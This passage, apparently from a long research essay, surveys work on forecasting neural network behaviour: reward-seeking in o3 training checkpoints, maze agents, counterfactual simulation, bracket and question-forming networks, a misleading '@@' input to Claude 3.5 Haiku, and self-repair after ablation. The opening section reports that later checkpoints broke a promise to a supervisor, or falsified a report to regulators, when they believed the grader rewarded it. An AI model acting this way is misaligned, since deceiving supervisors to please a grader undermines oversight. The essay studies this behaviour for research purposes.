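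They then applied the measure to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. But on two of the four main sets, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

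In another experiment, the model faced a choice with more serious consequences. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
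| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the percentages. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

With these results, someone who knows what the late checkpoint believes about its grader can forecast whether it will keep a promise in tasks like this one. Knowing only that it usually behaves honestly isn't enough, because the same checkpoint can be honest in 91% of cases or 13%. As with the mouse, only the information changes. Forecasting is much harder in situations without a grader, where "do what the grader rewards" doesn't favor any action. Højmark and colleagues point out that some models might satisfy the grader only as a means to another end, such as avoiding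 changes to themselves, and their measure doesn't distinguish these from models that seek reward for its own sake. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages may not apply to the models OpenAI released.

Not all reinforcement learning seems to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. So a forecaster can't assume that a model is a reward-seeker just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

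### When more variety makes the problem worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines what might explain the difference between models. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if an AI model rarely reasons this way at first.

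Variety in training removes a goal only if the goal fails in some of the training environments. It worked in CoinRun because "move right" fails when the coin lies elsewhere. But "do what the grader rewards" by definition earns a high reward in every environment, as long as the model guesses correctly what the grader rewards. Suppose developers divide training equally among 100 environments, each with its own shortcut. Each shortcut earns reward in only 1% of the training, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of it. If developers spread the same amount of training over 1,000 environments, each shortcut earns reward in only 0.1% of it, and the general strategy can still earn reward in all of it.

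A forecaster who knows that the training was varied can therefore treat narrow goals like "move right" as less likely and reward-seeking as more likely. This predicts which traits will spread during training. To predict what a particular model will do with a particular input, the forecaster still has to test that model, as Højmark and colleagues did, or examine its internals.

### Finding the target inside a maze-solving network

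In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner, so neither goal alone was enough to predict its route.

The network processes the picture of the maze through many channels, each of which works like a coarse map. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these channels to mark a different place, without moving the cheese, they could partly control where the agent went. This is stronger evidence than the critic's estimates in CoinRun, because changing the internal signal changed the agent's behaviour.

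Here the mechanistic work supplied part of a goal-level model, namely that the agent tends to head for the place these channels mark. With this model, a forecaster can account for some internal faults that they couldn't account for by watching the agent alone. If a fault shifted the marks to the bottom left, for example, the forecaster should raise the probability that the agent goes there, just as the chess computer's opponent would plan for a misplaced bishop. The forecast would still be uncertain, because the agent also tends to go to the corner. And if the fault affected only one of the eleven channels, the others would still mark the real cheese, so the agent's route might not change.

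## Unfamiliar inputs: forecasting from a network's internals

The researchers who studied the maze network examined its internals to explain behaviour they had already seen. Two groups have tried the harder task of studying a network on familiar inputs and then predicting how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Both had some success, but they disagree about whether an internal sign can predict behaviour without helping to cause it.

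### Checking whether the network still makes the same calculation

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the 2024 language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. They assumed that a network that answers reliably must be following a systematic procedure. If it still follows that procedure on an unfamiliar prompt, its answer is probably right.

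In one task, PriceTag, the prompt gives two amounts and the price of an item, and the network must say whether the price lies between them. A simple causal model of the task has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is true if the price is above the lower amount, Q is true if it is below the upper amount, and the answer is "yes" if both are true.

The researchers first look for P and Q inside the network, using only familiar prompts that the network answers correctly. They search for internal values that, when swapped between prompts, have the effect the simple model predicts. These swaps are the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. They found P in about layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

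The second step is to test an unfamiliar prompt. Suppose all the familiar prompts used dollars, and the new one is about an item costing £7.50 and the range £5 to £9. P should be true. The researchers run the network on this prompt and record the values where P is normally stored. They then take a familiar prompt for which P is false and Q is true, such as an item costing $2 and the range $3 to $8, so the network outputs "no". They overwrite P with the recorded values. If the output changes to "yes", the network has computed P for the pound prompt in its usual form. If it stays "no", the network has not computed P as it usually does, and its answer to the pound prompt is less trustworthy.

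They repeat the swap with many familiar prompts and do the same for Q. The score is the share of swaps that turn out as forecast. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation.

By this point the network has given its answer, so the method predicts only whether that answer is right. This has no practical use for PriceTag, because anyone can check the answer by comparing three numbers. In simpler tasks, such as naming the country a city is in, the researchers compare the result of each swap with the network's own answer to the unfamiliar prompt, so they don't need to know the right answer.

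### How well the check finds errors

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

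Besides PriceTag, there were four tasks:

- IOI: give the name that appears only once in a short passage.
- RAVEL: name a city's country.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions.
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter, even when asked which book a passage comes from.

The researchers compared their method with two common ones. The first, a confidence score, is the probability the network gave to the tokens of its answer. The second, an ordinary probe, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the network's internal activity, usually at the last token of the prompt, whether or not the network uses that activity to produce its answer.

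An ordinary probe did well on familiar prompts, scoring 0.955 on PriceTag against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. But when the researchers replaced the dollar signs with pound signs, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. The table shows seven of the ten changes they tried. The confidence column gives the best score from four versions of that method, which slightly favours it.

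| Task and change | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PriceTag: pounds instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL: all worked examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: a distracting fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
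| UnlearnHP: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The gain was largest where researchers understood the procedure well, as in PriceTag and IOI. It was small for MMLU, and on familiar MMLU questions a confidence score did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions, on subjects from algebra to international law, share only their multiple-choice format. The simple model describes how the network picks an option, so it can't be used to detect the network's mistakes about the law. Confidence scores were clearly better with longer Harry Potter passages.

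In the city task, counterfactual simulation was worth the extra work when the network made more errors. The prompt gave two worked examples from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the network was right 89% of the time, and the two methods predicted its errors equally well (0.933 for the best confidence score and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation). With examples from Suriname, the network was right 72% of the time, and the result for the confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

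A high AUC-ROC can still mean many false alarms, because the tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With pound signs, though, the network is right 91% of the time. Suppose a forecaster's threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is roughly what an AUC-ROC in the high 0.80s allows. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong. These flags are useful for deciding which answers to check first, but not for rejecting answers automatically.

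Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation, because each answer needs a separate run for every familiar prompt in the comparison. And someone has to propose the simple model first, which is difficult for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

### Predicting a rule before the new inputs arrive

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs after examining it only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, "(())" satisfies both rules, and "())(((" satisfies neither.

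All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. The other 176 fell in between.

This resembles CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "move right" fitted the training equally well. But on new strings, 18 of the networks followed a third rule, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the others. A forecaster who considered only rules that fit the training data would have missed this one, because it fails on many of the training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single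 layer and were trained without weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero and tends to remove unused parts.

To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads. At the end of a string, each head gives different weights to the earlier tokens. In "())(((", the third bracket is a violation because it is the second closing bracket after only one opening bracket. Some heads consistently gave violations more weight than other positions, or consistently less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did either in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Such a head seems to register the information needed to apply the nesting rule, although a network can classify every familiar string correctly just by counting.

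Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the networks that rejected most new strings didn't have one.

The researchers also tested the sign on networks they had set aside, and compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that used general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, that were not specific to nesting. The other used only the network's training settings (the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay). The table gives each method's AUC-ROC for identifying networks that follow the nesting rule.

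| What the forecaster uses | Training settings seen before | New combination of layers and weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a forecaster has already tested many networks trained the same way, knowing how a new network was trained is more useful for forecasting than looking inside it. When the combination of training settings is unfamiliar, that knowledge helps very little, but the internal signs are still useful.

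### The same approach with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, so nobody could tell from their settings which rule each had learned.

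The sign was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-verb rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, and about 40% of the 20 models without the head. Finding the head should therefore raise a forecaster's confidence only a little, while not finding it should lower that confidence considerably. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

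### Signs that work against the rule they predict

If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network worse at following the rule. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Networks that had these heads on the new strings rejected fewer of those strings after the ablation, so the heads had been helping them follow the nesting rule. The more common type, sign-matching heads, favour violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Networks with these heads rejected more of the new strings after the ablation. The presence of a sign-matching head was a good predictor that a network would follow the nesting rule,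 even though the head itself made the network reject fewer of the new strings.

Flattening all attention at once destroys much more than these patterns, so the researchers also ablated one head at a time and tried replacing each head's attention with its average pattern. Single-head ablations had weaker effects in the same directions. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may have a function on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings did consistently favour violations on the new ones.

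The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. The size of the effect on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with the size of the effect on new ones. Li and colleagues think that backup parts may compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a network could depend heavily on a part in unusual cases even if ablating that part had little effect in every test its developers ran.

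### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that a pattern of internal activity is a more reliable predictor on unfamiliar prompts if the network uses it to produce its answer. Many patterns accompany right answers on familiar prompts, but the ones the network doesn't use may stop doing so when the prompts change. The probe that failed on pound signs fits this argument. In their experiments, the few internal features that still predicted errors on new prompts were the ones that affected the answer.

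Some values in early layers, however, strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the network computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so only steps that sometimes fail are useful for predicting errors.

Li and colleagues reply that other sciences routinely predict from correlations. People with red hair tend to respond differently to painkillers, and a doctor can use this without thinking that hair colour affects pain. Similarly, an attention pattern can be a trace of the rule a network has learned without being part of how the network applies it.

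The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues judged one network's answers one by one. They had to measure the internal pattern on the unfamiliar prompt itself, where a pattern that was only correlated with the behaviour may no longer predict it. Li and colleagues measured their pattern on familiar strings, so the change to unfamiliar inputs couldn't affect the measurement. But they needed many similar networks to find out how well the pattern predicted behaviour. A company with one large model can't train 270 copies to learn which patterns go with which behaviour, and a pattern that was informative in one family of networks may not be in another.

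Correlations may be enough to forecast how an intact network handles strange inputs, but forecasting how a damaged one behaves requires knowing what causes its behavior. Dyeing someone's hair won't change their response to painkillers, even if hair color predicts it. Likewise, if part of a network correlates with a behavior without causing it, the correlation can't predict what damaging that part will do. An engineer who thought the sign-matching heads caused a network to follow the nesting rule would expect it to follow the rule less after losing them, when it would actually follow it more.

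### An input designed to mislead

A stricter test of a mechanistic model is to use it to predict a failure that nobody has seen. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model learns to start a new line if the next word won't fit, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers found the attention heads that do this counting and saw that they normally count from the previous line break.

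They then looked at the same heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, where "@@" marks the start of a section, some heads attended to those symbols instead. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary text could mislead the model. When the researchers did this without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to the symbols as well as to the line break, and the model stopped correctly predicting a new line, which it had given a probability of 79% before the change.

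To check whether any odd symbols would have this effect, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares 180 pairs of characters inserted in the same places. Most reduced the probability of a new line only moderately, and a new line usually remained the model's most likely prediction. The few pairs that seriously disrupted this prediction mostly came from computer code, and pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

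A forecaster who knew only that the model tries to break lines at the right width would have had no reason to worry about "@@". Once the mechanism is known, a goal-level description fits the failure quite well. The model behaves as if the line had started later than it did and the next word still fit. As with the misplaced bishop, the goal is unchanged and the information is wrong, but here only someone who had studied the heads could have predicted the false information.

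### A competition on mathematical reasoning

These studies mostly used simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition now under way that applies the idea to olympiad mathematics. Contestants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and have to predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions. Some alterations, such as new wording, renamed variables or typing errors, leave the answer unchanged. Another adds or removes a premise so that the problem has no solution, which the model should point out.

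Even strong models can fail these tests. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time, but only 60% of the time when it was reworded. Typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem from 60% to 30%.

The organisers tried two simple methods on one model, in tests where guessing would be right half the time. A probe of its internal activity was right in 58% of cases, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right in 69%. Both figures have wide margins of error.

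The AIMO Interpretability Challenge holds its closing workshop on 11 December 2026, and at least one team has already published its validation results. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how long it would need to reason through a problem. They predicted that a model that solved an easier problem would still solve it after it was altered. On the hidden validation cases, they were right in 10 of 14 for small models and 14 of 21 in the main competition. Always giving the same answer for each model (or, for the largest one, each level of reasoning effort) would have been right in 9 and 12 cases respectively, so their advantage could easily be luck.

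The method did better on 34 labelled cases, where it was right in 28. Giving the same answer every time was right in 18, and predicting from the length of the problem's text was right in 24. But the team had used these cases to decide that easier problems should count as safer. On a different collection of problems, the relationship reversed, and success on the harder problems was more likely to survive (AUC-ROC 0.35). Increasing or decreasing the internal pattern that the probes read also made no difference to how long the model reasoned, though the team tried only one strength and one layer. Huang and colleagues warn about this kind of sign, which failed when the problems changed and had no demonstrated effect on behaviour.

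Other results from the same team show that such methods can easily look better than they are. The team found that the organisers got 58% accuracy for the probe by picking the best layer after seeing the results. The average layer was right 50% of the time, and choosing the layer fairly gave 55%. One of the team's own methods had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 in their tests but then got 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

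They also looked at why models failed in a small sample of olympiad problems. The alteration that most often decided the outcome was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. When given similar contradictions in other competition problems, one small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. A forecaster could do well for this model without looking inside it, by assuming that it tries to produce a solution and doesn't check whether one exists.

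### Forecasting from past accuracy alone

The simplest alternative is to assume that a network will be about as accurate on new inputs as on old ones. This assumption works worst for the bracket networks. They all scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but their accuracy on new ones, judged by the nesting rule, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Li and colleagues designed their strings to produce such a split, and ordinary changes to the input do less damage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy always fell. The same language model's accuracy fell from 97% to 96% with longer Harry Potter passages, and from 98% to 71% when the researchers recast the repeated-name task as a question about a story. These figures probably overstate the typical loss, because the researchers looked for changes that caused noticeable drops. Still, a forecaster who knew only the starting accuracy could not have predicted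 which change would lower it by 1 percentage point and which by 27.

Past results are more useful when they come from similar networks facing a similar change. That is why training settings predicted the bracket networks' rules so well until new settings were used. Even with such results, deciding which answers to check requires a score for each answer, such as the network's confidence or the result of swapping its internal values.

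Testing a network on unfamiliar inputs is often easier than predicting its behavior from its internals. A handful of strings like "())(" would show whether a bracket network counts or checks nesting, so nobody would need to examine its attention. Li and colleagues could write those strings because they knew which two rules they wanted to tell apart. Internal signs are worth the effort mainly when nobody can anticipate the new inputs, or when checking the answers is slow and expensive. Counterfactual simulation suits the second case because it needs examples of right answers to familiar prompts but no examples of the network's mistakes.

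## Removed components: why networks often keep working

When researchers disable part of a language model, its answers often change much less than the part's normal contribution would suggest. A forecaster who adds up the parts' normal contributions will therefore overestimate the damage. A forecaster who assumes the network still aims at the right answer will often be correct that it keeps working, but can't predict how well, and for some parts will be completely wrong.

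### What replaces the missing part

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to choose a replacement for that part's output, because the rest of the network still needs a value there. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the part's output on another input.

Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right answer is the first name in a sentence and 4 when it is the second, and both cases are equally common. Mean ablation replaces both numbers with 5, which removes the information about which name is right but keeps what the two cases share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Resampling gives 4 or 6, so half the time it changes nothing. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, and it may also bias later parts of the network. If lower numbers push those parts toward the second name,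 0 pushes them further than the head's normal outputs do, so zero ablation could even improve the answer when the second name is right.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a case where the choice of replacement reverses the conclusion. They examined a tiny network that uses a known algorithm to calculate what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its internal connections supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing it removes information that the network needs. The right replacement for a forecaster depends on the fault. Zero ablation suits a part whose output is stuck at zero, but none of the three methods imitates random corruption of the weights.

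### Direct effect and total effect

In most language models, each attention head and each block of neurons adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, the network converts this total into a score for every possible next token. A token's probability is proportional to e^score, so a token that scores 1 point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

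The direct effect of removing a part is the change in a score if every other part keeps its normal output. The total effect is the change when later parts are free to respond to the altered running total. Self-repair is the difference between them:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.8. The direct effect of removal is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.8, so self-repair restores 1.2 points, or 60% of the direct loss. The table shows three ways this could happen.

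| What happens after the removal | The head's contribution | Everything else | Score of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A backup part starts to contribute | 2.0 → 0 | 0 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 1.2 |
| A later part stops cancelling the head | 2.0 → 0 | −1.2 → 0 | 0.8 → 0 |
| Normalisation amplifies the rest by 12% | 2.0 → 0 | 10 → 11.2 | 12 → 11.2 |

In the second row, a later part always subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds. The head's net contribution was only 0.8 in the healthy network, so calling this "repair" is misleading. In the third row, the network divides the running total by a measure of its size before calculating the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so as a side effect, the division leaves everything else slightly larger.

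### Backup heads in a small language model

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that stop just before a name. In one of them, Mary and John go to a store, and John then hands a drink to someone. The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 points, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

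They traced this ability to 26 heads that form a circuit, a set of connected parts responsible for a behaviour. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from John, and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads make the right name less likely, perhaps to prevent overconfidence.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, were now copying the name. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the other four had behaved in various ways.

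Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in more detail. In their experiment, removing the name movers cut the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise protected the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact network. The lead then fell by 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the backups' response had prevented about two thirds of the damage.

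Even a circuit that includes the backups can poorly predict how damage affects the full model. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. But when they searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that made the two leads differ by up to 3.09 points. Miller and colleagues showed that the 87% figure is also sensitive to the ablation method. By changing details such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, they got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit.

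### Larger models and ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the model's original answer, and late blocks of neurons that had been lowering that answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output.

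Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still increase redundancy. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a part, which would favour networks that keep working when that happens.

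In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models, mostly using a million tokens of ordinary text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the head made up for some of its loss. The amount varied greatly, even for the same head, from almost no repair on some tokens to a rise in the correct answer's score on others. They conclude that a simple rule such as "later parts repair 70% of the damage" is false.

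Two mechanisms help make up for a removed attention head. Normalisation made up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. The second mechanism is a few neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less when the head is gone. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so a forecaster can't rely on one "repair neuron".

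### Repair as a fixed response

A study from October 2026 disputes the idea that parts switch on when others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their output in steps. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal output, −1 is its output for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a typical later part followed a straight line:

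contribution = a + γ × dose

For example, with a = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, a part lowers the right answer's lead by 0.3 in the healthy network, raises it by 0.2 when the core's signal is gone, and raises it by 0.7 when the signal is reversed. To someone who tested only the healthy and deleted states, the part would seem to start compensating for the lost signal, but it follows the same rule in all three states.

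Of 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence for a smooth response, but the test doses lay between the fitted ones, and the response levelled off beyond −1. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven worked against the disturbed signal.

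The dose scale also helps explain why different ablation methods give different results. For the invented head that outputs 6 or 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 in every sentence, while zero ablation gives a dose of −5 when the normal output is 6 and +5 when it is 4. A researcher who zeroes this head to remove its signal therefore makes the signal five times as strong, and also reverses it when the normal output is 6.

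Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The measurements aren't directly comparable, because swapping a neuron's output for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the running total the way a deletion does. Gong and colleagues also found that normalisation was a minor factor for the backup heads, which kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

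Gong and colleagues found that the backups already contributed 0.57 in the healthy model, and contributed more as the researchers removed more of the name movers. Both groups therefore observed a gradual response, which could still be fixed even though Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that wake up. If the response is generally close to a straight line, a forecaster could measure it with small, safe disturbances and use the result to predict the effect of a complete failure.

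Some circuits may have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed from each of four models the circuit that represents whether something is animate. When they repeated the search that had identified it, they found no strong, compact replacement, though they could have missed a widely distributed one. Self-repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), further training on sentences like the one about Mary and John increased the self-repair of one of the name movers.

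### Forecasting the damage

Adding up the direct contributions of the missing parts overpredicts the damage when other parts compensate. In the invented example, this method forecasts a loss of 2.0, but the actual loss is 0.8. Another method is to remove each part separately, measure the total effects and add those up. This underpredicts the damage when the parts back each other up. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

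The second mistake is more dangerous in practice because a network that has lost its name movers still answers nearly as well as before but has used up much of its reserve, like the weakened heater that kept the room at 20 °C by running at 95% of its maximum. Testing the network's answers would barely reveal the first fault, and the next one could do far more harm than it would in a healthy network.

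The goal-level forecast, that the model still aims to name the indirect object, correctly predicts that "Mary" usually stays ahead after the name movers are removed. It doesn't predict whether its lead will fall by 5% or 50%, and it gives no reason to expect the model to cope with losing these three heads but not its first layer. A forecaster could allow for some damage by assuming the model is less competent, as β does for the mouse, but would have to see the damage first to know how much less.

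Researchers can answer all of these questions for a known fault and prompt by running a damaged copy. Knowing in advance which parts will compensate is harder. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity and individual effect in the healthy network as an irrelevant part. They therefore rank parts by how much their importance grows after a removal. This ranking identified the eight backup heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the healthy network. When they tested the same idea on other circuits, it agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

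Their proof doesn't rule out finding clues in the connections between parts. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction a core neuron writes to the running total with the direction each later part is sensitive to. Using only the weights, they could roughly rank the later parts by how strongly they respond, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models, but the comparison doesn't show whether a part will support or oppose the core.

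### Whether self-repair aims at the right answer

Self-repair is not error correction, so it does not give a goal-level model the kind of mechanism it had for the heating controller. A goal can survive a fault only if the system can detect its error. While a network calculates one token, information moves only forward through the layers, so no part can use the final scores to go back and adjust them. The network also has no signal of the right answer to compare them with.

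A later layer can, however, respond to what is missing from the running total. Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which the running total is a guess that each layer refines. If an early head has not copied the name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head may respond by copying the name. As evidence, they report that the backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, and that they begin to do so in the original task if they receive the running total that the name movers normally receive. But heads that do some basic jobs, such as tracking the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

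At least some self-repair is a by-product of normalisation. In one small model, zeroing a helpful head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct answer's score. The model had no later heads or neurons that could respond to the change, so the whole effect came from normalisation.

Another test is to cause the same amount of damage by removing different heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. Removing these sets did not trigger the backup name movers (AUC-ROC 0.40, slightly worse than guessing). A system that reacted only to a worse answer should have used the same backups each time. The result isn't decisive, since the researchers matched the damage that remained after any repair, and an error-correcting system might use different parts to compensate for different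 removals.

A more direct test would use sentences that the model tends to get wrong. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases when they added a sentence repeating the right one, such as a remark about Mary's day just before John hands over the milk. A researcher could remove the name movers in cases where they favour John. If later parts correct errors, the model should then choose Mary more often. If the backups merely do the same job with the same misleading signal, they will copy "John" too, and the model will still make the mistake. The second outcome seems more likely from the evidence so far.

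### Removing whole layers

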